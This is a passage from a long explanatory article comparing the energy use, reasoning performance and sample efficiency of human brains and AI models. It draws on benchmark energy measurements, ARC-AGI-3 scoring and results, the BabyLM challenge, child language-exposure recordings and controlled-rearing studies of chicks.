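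The spread among the models is larger than the gap between the best of them and a brain. More reasoning does not reliably produce more correct answers. Yang and Armour compared 44 models with their reasoning mode on and off. The mode multiplied energy use by 3.7 on average and raised the median score by 4.5 points. Eight models scored lower with it on, partly because they used up their token allowance before reaching an answer. When Yang and Armour doubled the largest allowance, one model used about 240 times as much energy as another per extra point gained on the AIME.

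### Office work and software

Exam problems are short and have one right answer. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark, contains tasks such as drafting a financial report or a design drawing, drawn from 44 occupations. Professionals did the same tasks. For *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran open models as agents on the 220 public tasks. An agent works in many steps, opening files and running programs. They measured the energy used by the processors and memory while the server handled 20 tasks at once.

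The most capable model tested, GLM 5.2, used 0.43 megajoules per attempt. Another language model judged whether the result was at least as good as the professional's. The success rate, weighted by the economic size of each occupation, was about 58 per cent, so each success took 0.43 ÷ 0.58, or about 0.74 megajoules.

The human figure is less certain because Patwardhan and colleagues give the average time for these tasks as 404 minutes (about 6.7 hours) in one place and 9.49 hours in another. The professionals also reported their own times.

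| Human time per task | Source | Brain energy at 20 watts |
|---|---|---|
| 2.34 hours (median) | Zeinali and colleagues | 0.17 megajoules |
| 5 hours (median) | Patwardhan and colleagues | 0.36 megajoules |
| 404 minutes (mean) | Patwardhan and colleagues | 0.48 megajoules |
| 9.49 hours (mean) | Patwardhan and colleagues | 0.68 megajoules |

The model's figure is a mean, so it is fairer to compare it with the two human means. By that comparison, GLM 5.2 uses 1.1 to 1.5 times as much energy as the brain. The two are close enough that the hardware alone can change the result. Zeinali and colleagues ran a smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, on one graphics processor and on eight. Both setups produced work of nearly the same value, but the model used 0.16 megajoules per attempt on one processor and 0.52 on eight. If the single-processor version succeeded on half the tasks, it would use 0.32 megajoules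 per success, less than a brain uses in 404 minutes.

The success rate is uncertain too. The judging model agreed with human experts on only 23 of 32 comparisons. When Zeinali and colleagues compared GLM 5.2 with professionals who had used AI, it matched them about half as often. That lower rate would raise the energy per success to about 1.5 megajoules.

In practice, someone also has to check the result. Patwardhan and colleagues found that an expert took 109 minutes on average to review a model's work, and they calculated the time and cost of a procedure in which the expert tries the model once, reviews the result and redoes the task if it isn't good enough. The same procedure can be costed in energy, with 0.13 megajoules for the reviewer's brain and 0.48 for redoing a failed task:

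0.43 + 0.13 + (0.42 × 0.48) = 0.76 megajoules

An unaided expert's brain uses 0.48. By this calculation, an expert with help finishes the task in about 30 per cent less time, but the task takes almost 60 per cent more energy.

For software, there are fewer measurements and the estimates differ more. Luo and colleagues gave their agent 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real faults in open-source programs. Working on one task at a time, it used 2,989 kilojoules per task, which a brain would take 41 hours to use. The server used much of that energy while waiting for the agent's tests to run. During the tests, the graphics processors' power draw fell from about 800 watts to 150, but the rest of the machine stayed on.

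Companies that run closed models publish little about their energy use, so outsiders estimate it from token counts. In *Re-Reading Is Not Free*, Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues (2026) analysed ten weeks in which one engineer used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, on 752 tasks. Two methods gave estimates of about 10 and about 250 kilowatt-hours for the total energy used. The lower estimate works out to 48 kilojoules per task, which a brain uses in 40 minutes, and the higher to 1,200 kilojoules, which a brain uses in almost 17 hours.

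The two methods give different estimates because they treat re-read tokens differently. An agent sends its whole working history back to the model at every step, and about 95 per cent of the tokens in the record were old material re-read from storage. The lower estimate counts only the tokens the model writes, while the higher one adds a small amount of energy for each stored token it reads. No one has checked either method against metered energy use for histories this long. Vartziotis and colleagues also estimate that starting each task with an empty history would have cut the higher figure by about 60 per cent.

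The engineer's brain would use 8 kilowatt-hours over ten 40-hour working weeks. The agent therefore used either slightly more energy than that or about 30 times more, and nobody outside the company can yet tell which.

### What to count

Every calculation so far has counted the whole brain's energy use and, for AI models, whatever the researchers measured. The AIME problem shows how much these choices matter.

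| What is counted for one AIME problem | Energy |
|---|---|
| Contestant: extra energy of thinking hard (1 watt) | 0.7 kilojoules |
| Contestant: whole brain (20 watts) | 14 kilojoules |
| Contestant: whole body (100 watts) | 72 kilojoules |
| Contestant: average person's share of world energy use (about 2,400 watts) | about 1,700 kilojoules |
| Model: server, if batched as well as chat requests | 10 kilojoules |
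| Model: graphics processors only, one problem at a time | 184 kilojoules |
| Model: whole server, one problem at a time | 313 kilojoules |
| Model: data centre, one problem at a time | 376 kilojoules |

The first row counts only the extra watt, the 5 per cent that effortful thinking adds to the brain's energy use. According to Quanta Magazine, at least half of the brain's energy budget goes to keeping neurons electrically ready to fire, and the neuroscientist Jordan Theriault thinks that most of it serves to manage the body. The first row leaves all of that out, although the brain needs this readiness to think. The model's server has a similar background energy use. In Luo and colleagues' measurements, components other than the graphics processors used 41 to 45 per cent of the energy. The last row adds 20 per cent for cooling and other overheads, as Vartziotis and colleagues do.

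The right row depends on the question. For the claim that brains reason more efficiently than machines, the fairest comparison is the whole brain against the whole server, since each includes everything the device needs to work and nothing else. Including the body is reasonable because a brain can't run without one, but it raises the human figure fivefold for reasons unrelated to how neurons compute.

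A person's share of world energy use covers heating, transport and manufactured goods. It is relevant to how much energy a society uses per report written, but it would be a mistake to count it as energy saved when a model does the work. A person who hands a problem to a model still eats and heats a home. They save at most the extra watt their brain would have used on the problem, and the model's energy use adds to the total.

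### Upbringing and training

The sums above leave out how the contestant and the model became able to solve the problem. Olin-Ammentorp estimates the energy cost of human learning from the whole body, on the grounds that all of it may take part in gathering experience:

25 years × 8,766 hours × 100 watts ≈ 22 megawatt-hours

Counting the whole body, an upbringing takes about 22 megawatt-hours, roughly the energy needed to train a model with 10 billion parameters. The largest training runs in Olin-Ammentorp's comparison use thousands of megawatt-hours, and every 1,000 megawatt-hours equals about 45 upbringings. Counting only the brain, an upbringing takes 4.4 megawatt-hours, so 1,000 megawatt-hours equals nearly 230 upbringings.

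Olin-Ammentorp sees an extreme divide between the brain and such a model, because the brain learns with the same energy but has at least 10,000 times as many synapses as the model has parameters. This comparison assumes that learning can change every synapse, and Olin-Ammentorp concedes that this may make the gap look inflated. Most of a child's 22 megawatt-hours also goes to growing, moving and staying warm.

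People use much less energy to learn than models do mostly because they are more sample-efficient, meaning they need far fewer words. At two tokens per word and 200 words per minute, reading aloud the 33 trillion tokens of the larger DeepSeek model's training text would take about 157,000 years. A brain that listened throughout would use 27 billion watt-hours, at least as much as the training runs in Olin-Ammentorp's comparison. Per word, then, a brain does not use dramatically less energy than a model in training.

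*Sam Altman gets defensive about AI's massive electricity usage* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports remarks by OpenAI's chief executive at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. Altman accepted that AI's energy use was a fair concern, but objected to comparing the energy used to train a model with the energy a person uses to answer one question. "It also takes a lot of energy to train a human," he said, citing 20 years of life and food, as well as the evolution of the 100 billion people who had ever lived. He argued that the fair comparison is between the energy a person and an already trained model each use to answer a question, and that AI has "probably" caught up on that measure.

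Some reports blurred the basis for Altman's conclusion. Futurism placed it directly after his remarks about upbringing and evolution, as though it depended on counting the energy they used. In Quiroz-Gutierrez's account, the conclusion leaves out training on both sides and compares only the energy used to answer a question.

The claim about answers is plausible for short ones. Altman had earlier put an average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours, which a brain uses in about a minute, and many questions people ask a chatbot would take them longer than that to answer. But the figure dates from June 2025, before GPT-5, and covers an average query. On reasoning problems and agent work, the measurements above show models ranging from clearly more efficient than a brain to many times less efficient.

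He is right that a comparison that counts learning on one side has to count it on the other, but comparing one training run with one upbringing is misleading, because a trained model serves many users and an educated person does the work of one. If a person works 2,000 hours a year for 40 years, an upbringing that used 22 megawatt-hours adds about 270 watt-hours to each working hour, or 55 watt-hours to a 12-minute problem. A model that took a billion watt-hours to train and then answered a billion queries a day for a year would add only 0.003 watt-hours to each answer, about 1 per cent of the energy for answering it.

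Training therefore adds far less energy per answer when a model is widely used. For a popular model, even a training run a hundred times larger would add only about 0.27 watt-hours per answer. By contrast, a 10-billion-parameter model that gave only a million answers before its owner replaced it would have used about 22 watt-hours of training energy for each one.

A commentator on the Substack page joshbrake rejected the comparison itself, arguing that Altman's reply presents people as an earlier and less efficient version of the same product, and that anyone who debates whether the two use equal energy has already accepted this view. No measurement can answer that moral objection, but there is also a practical one. Parents don't raise children to produce answers, so counting 20 years of meals toward a person's answers attributes to work energy that would be used anyway.

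Evolution also belongs on the AI side of the comparison. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so the 100 billion lives that Altman counted also helped produce the models' training data.

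## People and models on the same unfamiliar puzzles

Exam problems and office tasks resemble models' training data, so the energy a model uses on them partly reflects that training. Comparing reasoning requires problems that are new to both people and models. The AI researcher François Chollet designed a series of such tests, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which he founded with Mike Knoop, runs them. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, uses games instead.

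### Games without instructions

Each game in *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Players know which moves are available, but not what the moves do or what the goal is. They have to experiment, guess what counts as winning and plan how to get there.

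Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones. The designers left out numbers, letters and familiar symbols so that players would need only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. They ran programs that pressed keys at random to check that luck would almost never get a player past the first level. The public can play 25 of the 135 games. The foundation keeps 55 for testing commercial models and 55 for its annual competition.

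The test measures action efficiency, meaning how few moves a player needs to finish a level the first time they see it. Only moves in the game count, so players can think as long as they like between moves. Someone who works out the rules from three key presses does better than someone who tries everything.

### How people did

The foundation tested 486 members of the public in San Francisco, none chosen for skill at puzzles. Each session lasted 90 minutes and paid $115 to $140, plus $5 for every game the person finished. Participants got through about nine games per session. About ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished it.

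ARC Prize's statement that people can solve 100 per cent of the games does not mean that a typical person solves them all. Its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games, and players finished the game in 145 of them, or 42 per cent. All ten people who tried one game finished it, while only two of 14 finished another. The public games are also meant to be easier than the private ones.

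### The score and the objections to it

For each level, the foundation takes the number of moves used by the median person who finished it and divides it by the number the AI used. It then squares the result:

level score = (human moves ÷ AI moves)², up to a maximum of 115 per cent

Suppose the median person finishes level 4 in 20 moves and an AI takes 40. The AI scores (20 ÷ 40)², or 25 per cent, on that level. Each level's weight equals its number, so later levels count for more. In a six-level game the weights add up to 21, so level 4 is worth 4/21 of the game, or about 19 points out of 100, and the AI earns a quarter of those. An AI that finishes level 4 but no later level can score at most 10/21 of the game, or 48 per cent, however few moves it uses. The final score is the average over all games.

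At launch, the foundation used a stricter baseline, the second-best of ten first-time players, and capped each level at 100 per cent. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* cautioned that this scoring did not measure machines and people on the same scale. ARC Prize found two faults. In at least one game, a blind early choice could prevent a player from finishing in the fewest moves, so an unusually good run might owe a lot to luck. The cap also meant that a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one still finished below 100 per cent. The foundation switched to the median player and raised the cap to 115 per cent, which increased scores by only about half a percentage point.

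The new baseline is still higher than an average person's performance, because the median includes only people who finished the level. In one public game, only two of 14 players finished, so the baseline for the last level comes from those two. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48 per cent on the public games.

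Squaring the ratio is harder to defend, because it makes a model look worse than its move count does. A model that needs three times as many moves as a person scores 11 per cent, where a plain ratio would give 33. The foundation squares the ratio because it thinks that giving half marks to a player that used twice as many moves as a person would reward trial and error too generously. It took the idea from a measure of robot navigation, though that measure uses the plain ratio.

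The squared penalty cannot explain models' very low early scores. The foundation stops a model once it has used five times the human number of moves on a level, so the lowest ratio of human to model moves on a finished level is one-fifth. Squaring that ratio gives a score of 4 per cent instead of 20 per cent, so the penalty can reduce a score fivefold at most. A model that scored 0.5 per cent would have scored no more than 2.5 per cent without it.

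### From below 1 per cent to 100 per cent

The best model score on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 was 0.5 per cent, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.4 per cent, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.2 per cent and xAI's Grok-4.20 0.1 per cent. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 later set a record of 1.5 per cent, at a cost of more than $10,000. According to ARC Prize's *Results*, GPT-5.6 then reached 7.8 per cent on 9 July and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent on 24 July.

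Part of the problem was the software that connected the models to the games. OpenAI found that it deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time from a list of past moves and brief notes. When the history grew past 175,000 characters, the software also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI changed two settings so the model kept its reasoning and summarised old material instead of losing it. On the public games, the model's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote about one-sixth as much text. The gain came from what the model could remember, since its architecture and training data had not changed.

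ARC Prize replied that its standard setup keeps comparisons between companies fair by leaving out company-specific features, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. In that setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. ARC Prize now also publishes results from a second setup, which lets the model use its provider's memory features.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, had best scores of 62.7 per cent with the standard setup and 99.9 per cent with the memory features, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives similar pairs of scores for newer models.

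| Model | Standard setup | Provider's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

Claude Fable 5.2's score of 97.7 per cent comes from ARC Prize's results page. The page does not label the setup, but the score is too high to be the standard one. Smaller models are still far behind. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 2.6 per cent in November.

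The memory features seem fairer for comparing models with people, because a person playing one of these games remembers what they were thinking a move ago. The standard setup is better for comparing one company's model with another's.

Astra also used fewer moves than people. In a run that scored 98.6 per cent, it beat the median person on 96 per cent of levels and used 51.7 per cent fewer moves per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient in their moves even after machines could finish the games. Instead, it found that frontier models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game's rules. Astra kept notes in a compact shorthand, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next.

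Astra learned more from each move than people did, but the move count doesn't measure how much thinking went into each one. Pressing a key takes a person almost no effort, and the $5 bonus depended on finishing a game, however many moves the player made. Many players probably pressed a key to see what it did when they could have worked it out by thinking. A model that reasons at length before every move should need fewer moves.

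The games also do not cover all of reasoning, since they have fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence.

### What a game costs

The run that scored 99.9 per cent cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games that the foundation keeps for testing commercial models.

ARC Prize compares this with the cost of a person. Participants received $115 for attempting about nine games, or $12.78 per attempt before bonuses. A brain running at 20 watts uses 0.03 kilowatt-hours in a 90-minute session. At $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, that energy costs 0.6 cents, or 0.067 cents per game attempted. The model's price per game is about 500,000 times the brain's energy cost.

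That ratio is misleading because it compares a commercial price with the cost of electricity alone. The $342 also pays for chips, buildings, staff and any profit. Comparing prices gives a much smaller gap. If people finish 42 per cent of the games they attempt, as they did with the public ones, each finished game costs about $30 in fees and $5 in bonus. The model costs about ten times as much as a paid participant. The gap would be smaller on the private games, since people finish fewer of those.

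OpenAI has not published the model's energy use. If only 1 per cent of the price went on electricity, the model would have used about 17 kilowatt-hours per game, some 5,000 times as much as a brain uses in ten minutes. Dividing the brain's energy by the share of games that people finish would still leave a gap of about 2,000 times. The 1 per cent is a guess, but the true figure would have to be extremely small for the model to match the brain. The model almost certainly uses far more energy than people do, although it does better on moves.

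More reasoning did not always raise the cost. With the standard setup, Astra scored 35.2 per cent for $49,791 without extended reasoning, and 62.7 per cent for $26,098 at the highest reasoning setting. The cost probably fell because a model that plans well makes fewer moves, and it must reread the game's history at every move.

### Entries that ran offline

The foundation's yearly contest gives a better idea of the energy these games require, because its rules limit the hardware. ARC Prize 2026 took place on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, and entries had to run without internet access, so they could not use the large commercial models. According to ARC Prize (2026), the first mid-year prize for ARC-AGI-3 went to a small open model from the company Tufa Labs, which played by writing and running Python programs. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs also won the final ARC-AGI-3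 contest in December, with 72.56 per cent.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another strong entry, which uses Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 176 billion parameters. Frieder shrank the model by removing some of its parts and storing many of the remaining parameters in three bits each. The program tries a few moves at a time, then saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts to files it can consult later. Frieder did not train it on the test games. It scored 75.56 per cent on the contest's public leaderboard, using one RTX PRO 6000 graphics processor for nine hours.

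That processor draws at most 600 watts, so the run used up to 5.4 kilowatt-hours. If it covered 55 games, each one took about ten minutes, about as long as a participant in San Francisco took. At 600 watts against a brain's 20, the processor would then have used about 30 times as much energy as a brain. The rest of the computer would add to that, but the gap would still be much smaller than any plausible estimate for Astra, though the score is lower too.

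Frieder concludes that no single component explains the result, which came from many choices about design, training and how the model is run. The contest is therefore poor evidence on whether wiring matters, because the entries differ in too many ways at once. The small brain-inspired models that researchers have tried on the earlier ARC tests have the same problem.

In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger present AlexNot, which uses no neural network and searches for a short program that reproduces a puzzle's examples. It solved 13.33 per cent of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, using 30 seconds of ordinary processor time per puzzle, which cost $0.000035. At the electricity price that ARC Prize used, that money buys about 630 joules. A person takes about 300 seconds to work on one of these puzzles, and the brain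 uses 6,000 joules in that time.

AlexNot therefore uses about a tenth of the brain's energy per puzzle attempted. Per puzzle solved, it uses about 4,700 joules, close to the brain's figure, and the puzzles it solves are probably the easier ones. Its low energy use also depends on knowledge its designers supplied as hand-written pattern matchers for basic ideas. Newer systems score far higher. The best contest entry of 2026 solved 91.25 per cent of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, according to Faisal.

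### Longer for people, more tokens for models

People and models can also be compared on how their effort changes as problems get harder. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (PNAS, 2025), de Varda and colleagues gave both groups seven kinds of reasoning problem, from arithmetic to ARC's grid puzzles. They timed the people and counted the tokens in the models' chains of thought. Problems that took people longer also took models more tokens, both among problems of the same kind and between different kinds.

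The finding suggests that the same problems tend to be hard for people and models, possibly because some problems need more steps whoever solves them. It does not show whether people or models are more efficient, because a correlation ignores scale. Suppose three problems take a person 10, 20 and 40 seconds. One model writes 100, 200 and 400 tokens to solve them, and another writes 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000. Both models' token counts correlate perfectly with the person's times, but the second model writes 100 times as many tokens.

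In the same example, the brain uses more energy than the first model and less than the second. The brain uses 200 joules on the 10-second problem. At the 0.92 joules per token that Luo and colleagues measured on a busy server, the first model uses 92 joules, less than half as much as the brain, and the second uses 9,200 joules, 46 times as much.

Batching alone can change the energy a model uses per token about thirtyfold. Token counts are unaffected by this variation, so they are a sensible way to study puzzle difficulty but a poor way to compare a model's energy use with a brain's.

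### Easy questions and repeated tries

ARC-AGI-3 reports one score for each setting of a model, so it shows little about how often the model would fail if it tried again. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues (2026) at Google wrote 544 questions that people find easy, starting from questions that at least one model had got wrong, and gave them to 18 models. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86 per cent when a model had to be right on repeated tries and on close variants of the same question.

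Some of that fall is unavoidable. A model with a 97 per cent chance of getting each try right will get three in a row right 91 per cent of the time, and five in a row 86 per cent of the time. People also slip on easy questions when they answer many of them, so the 86 per cent would be more informative beside a human score under the same rule. But an error on one easy question in seven is a lot for anyone who wants to rely on a model, and Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure the best a model can do and hide the worst.

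Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with those questions than with text. ARC-AGI-3 would not reveal this weakness, because its designers wanted to test reasoning and not perception. People see a picture of each grid, while the models receive it as text. Astra's lead in moves therefore applies to games whose contents it can read symbol by symbol. It may not carry over to tasks where the player first has to interpret what it sees, which the brain also does on the same 20 watts.

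## Learning from small amounts of experience

Frontier models can now learn a new game in fewer moves than people need, but only after training on more text than anyone could read aloud in a thousand lifetimes. The case that brains learn from less experience is much stronger if we count all experience from birth. Researchers have tested this idea with children, newly hatched chicks and neurons grown in a dish.

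### How many words a child hears

Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimated that a child hears at most about a million words a month, and about 100,000 in homes where people talk little. That comes to between 6 and 60 million words by age five. A 20-year-old who also reads two or three books a week might reach a total of 400 million.

Recordings made since then broadly support these figures. *The First 1,000 Days (1kD) Project* (Raviv, Hasenfratz and colleagues, 2026) describes cameras and microphones that ran for 12 to 14 hours a day in 15 American homes during the first years of a child's life. Software found the minutes when the child was in the room and someone was speaking, and transcribed them. In a companion paper, *The Richness of Experience*, Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026) counted roughly 6 to 27 million words for each of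 eight children. The child they call Coral heard about 10 million a year, which would make 50 million by age five, near the top of Frank's range.

The counts are rough. When two people transcribed the same half-minute of household noise, they disagreed on about half the words, and the software did about as well as a second person. The recordings also leave out everything the child heard outside the home.

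The larger DeepSeek model's training text comes to 16.5 trillion words, assuming two tokens per word. That ratio is a high estimate, so the true gaps are probably wider than those in the table.

| Learner | Words | DeepSeek's training text is larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old, little talk at home | 6 million | 2,750,000 |
| Five-year-old, a lot of talk at home | 60 million | 275,000 |
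| 20-year-old who reads a lot | 400 million | 41,000 |

In 2023 Frank estimated that models trained on 500 billion to a trillion tokens receive three to five orders of magnitude more language than children do. Training sets have since grown more than thirtyfold, which has widened the gap.

Part of the gap reflects what each learner ends up knowing, since the model can write software and discuss organic chemistry in many languages and a five-year-old can't. But Frank points out that even a child who has heard very little language can learn the rules of a new board game from an explanation, while language models trained on human amounts of text could at best produce incoherent continuations.

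Frank offers three explanations for the child's advantage, which could all be true. Evolution may have given infants a head start, perhaps through specific patterns of brain connectivity. Children also see, touch and smell the things that words refer to. And much of the language they hear comes from people who are responding to them. Only the first explanation concerns wiring. Frank adds that some of the gap may come from the tests, since researchers give children simple tasks with plenty of help and give models hard ones.

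The amount of talk seems to matter for children too. *Everyday language input and production in 1,001 children from six continents* (Bergelson et al., 2023) found that children who heard more talk from adults produced more speech themselves. This correlation may not be causal, since talkative parents may also pass on genes for talkativeness.

### Language models trained on a child's worth of text

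The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, tests what a language model can learn from about as many words as a child hears. The 2025 rules, described in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025), allowed entrants to the main track up to 100 million words, which a child in a talkative home would take a little over eight years to hear. A smaller track allowed 10 million. Models could go through the text only about ten times, because the organisers considered dozens or hundreds of repetitions implausible for a child.

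The organisers' text has roughly as many words as a child hears, but only 29 million of its 100 million words are speech to children. The rest includes film subtitles, children's stories and an encyclopaedia in simple English.

One of the main tests, BLiMP, uses pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the cats are asleep" and "the cats is asleep". A model passes a pair if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. Some of the 2025 models did about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Rozner, Weissweiler and Shain (2025) also found that models from the previous year's challenge had learned a variety of grammatical constructions, including hard ones.

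The models had more trouble with meaning. All of them scored below people on GLUE, a set of tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Charpentier and colleagues also highlight a study in which models trained on 100 million words did far worse than children at noticing when a speaker breaks the unwritten rules of conversation, for instance by giving an irrelevant answer.

The competition also allows a rough comparison between a better design and more data. Charpentier and colleagues report a combined score out of 100 for the language tasks.

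| Model | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, a standard transformer | 49.1 | 55.4 |
| GPT-BERT, best version | 57.3 | 63.0 |
| Best new entry in 2025 | 58.3 | 58.4 |

GPT-BERT, which won in 2024, learns partly by filling in blanks in a sentence and partly by predicting the next word. With 10 million words it beat GPT-2 by 8.2 points, while giving GPT-2 ten times as much text raised its score by 6.3. At this scale, a better design improved the score slightly more than ten times as much data did.

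This is weak support for the wiring claim, though. GPT-BERT differs from GPT-2 in its training task, internal layers and training schedule, and the organisers describe their GPT-2 as a naive baseline. Both models use attention, so neither has anything like a brain's sparse connections. Charpentier and colleagues credit both architectural changes and changes to the training objective.

The 2026 round has continued in the same direction. By May, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026), the best English BLiMP score after training on about 100 million words was 80.75 per cent, and models trained on 50 million words of Dutch or Chinese scored about the same on versions of the test in those languages. *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) describes a model with 12 million parameters that uses extra computation in place of more parameters. After training on 10 million words, it scored 71.2 per cent on BLiMP,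 while a GPT-2 with ten times as many parameters scored 65.2. But GPT-2 had the higher overall score, 37.4 to 35.4.

None of these models can do what Frank's child does with a new board game. Charpentier and colleagues looked into giving the models some of the tests as plain prompts, with no worked examples or further training. They concluded that models trained on so little text do not reliably develop the ability to learn from a prompt. They cite evidence that the circuits a transformer needs for this develop only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training text, at least 20 times what a five-year-old has heard. That figure comes from ordinary transformers, so a different design might need less.

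*LittleLearner* (Li, Zeller and colleagues, 2026) restricted the content of the training text rather than its amount. The researchers filtered a large web collection down to material from the American elementary-school curriculum, which left 88 billion tokens, still about 300 times as many words as an 11-year-old could have heard. They trained models with up to 5 billion parameters on this text. For comparison, they trained models with the same architecture on the same number of unfiltered tokens.

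Li and colleagues found that larger models did better on school-level problems and slightly better on problems just beyond them, but size helped little with more advanced ones. Further training and worked examples in the prompt did not help with those. With the architecture fixed, the content of the training text limited performance. A different architecture might have done better, but the study did not compare architectures.

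### One child's sounds and sights

Written text gives a model words that are already separated and spelled, whereas an infant hears a continuous stream of sound. Raviv and colleagues therefore trained a separate network on the speech around each of eight children. Each network started with random connection strengths and received the speech in the order the child had heard it. One part of the network learned to sort 20-millisecond slices of sound into 512 kinds, and a second part, a transformer, learned to predict the next sound from the previous ones. A word counted as learned once the network had confidently predicted its sounds at least 15 times.

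The networks learned 36 to 38 of the 39 English speech sounds and thousands of words. Parents filled in monthly questionnaires about 649 common words, so Raviv and colleagues could compare each network with its child. On average, the network reached each stage of vocabulary growth within 22 days of the child.

That match is less impressive than it sounds, because Raviv and colleagues adjusted the learning rate, the amount of repetition and the frequency of updates separately for each child. They also replaced the noisy recordings with clean synthetic speech generated from the transcripts. And a network can predict the sound of "spoon" without understanding the word, whereas the parents reported which words their child understood.

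The networks needed a lot of repetition. Coral's network learned few words when it processed each day's speech only once. It did well when it processed 25 to 30 times as much speech each day as Coral had heard, with the extra drawn mostly from recent days. Raviv and colleagues compare this to the way a sleeping brain replays the day's events. If children do replay that much, the small number of words they hear understates how much processing they do. Otherwise, the network is much less sample-efficient than a child in one respect, because it needs 25 to 30 exposures where a child needs one.

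The amount of speech also mattered. With 10 per cent of the daily recordings, a little under an hour a day, Coral's network had learned none of the 649 words after two years. With about 30 per cent, it had learned 80. With 70 per cent, it learned about 90 per cent as many words as it did with all the recordings.

Much less data can be enough for an easier task. *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used 61 hours of video from a camera worn by a boy called Sam between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The footage covered about 1 per cent of his waking hours, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Learns Words From a Human Baby’s Perspective, Using Headcam Footage*, and contained around 250,000 spoken words.

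Their model has one network for pictures and one for transcribed speech. Training moves the two networks' outputs closer together when a picture and an utterance occurred at the same time, and further apart when they did not. In the test, the model had to choose which of four pictures matched a word. It was right about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

Sam's model learned from far fewer hours than Coral's network needed because the researchers had simplified its task. The transcripts gave it whole words, so it never had to find the boundaries between them, and the test covered only a couple of dozen everyday things. Brenden Lake, the study's senior author, told Scientific American that "Today's models don't need as much input as they're getting" to make meaningful generalisations. The experiment supports his claim for matching common nouns to pictures, but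 it did not test how much text a model needs to reason.

Emin Orhan and Lake asked a similar question about vision alone in work also published in 2024. They trained general-purpose networks on 200 hours of unlabelled head-camera video from one child. The best of them averaged about 70 per cent of the performance of a strong network trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. They concluded that networks can learn a lot from a child's visual experience without strong built-in assumptions.

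Later studies have tested how far these results depend on the details. Vong and Lake's follow-up, *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025), used automatic transcription to get seven times as much training data and extended the work to three children. Critics had objected that models usually go over the same recordings many times in random order, which no child does. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) addresses this objection with a model that learned to match words to things in a single pass through the recordings, in chronological order.

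Built-in assumptions help somewhat. In head-camera recordings, the thing a parent names is often missing from the picture or surrounded by clutter. In *Objects Before Words*, Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues (2026) gave their model a bias towards tracking whole objects over time, and it scored 2.6 points higher than Vong's on the same kind of test. An infant born ready to see objects may have a similar advantage.

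Outside knowledge is also hard to keep out of these experiments. *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) started with 478 hours of video from three infants and kept 138. One of its filters was an existing model that scored how well the speech matched the video, and that model had been trained on far more material than any infant sees. The filter made the data cleaner than what the infants actually saw and heard.

### Chicks raised in virtual worlds

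Researchers cannot control everything a human infant sees, but they can do this with chicks, which walk on their first day and need no parents. *Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks* (2021), from Justin Wood's laboratory, describes the method. The chicks hatch in darkness, and each then lives alone in a chamber where the only object is a virtual one on a display wall.

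Chicks become attached to the first conspicuous object they see and try to stay close to it. *Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (2021) describes a test of object recognition based on this behavior. During training, the object turned through only 60 degrees. Later, one wall showed the familiar object and the opposite wall showed a new one, and cameras recorded which wall the chick preferred. The test is difficult because turning an object can change its image more than replacing it with a different object does.

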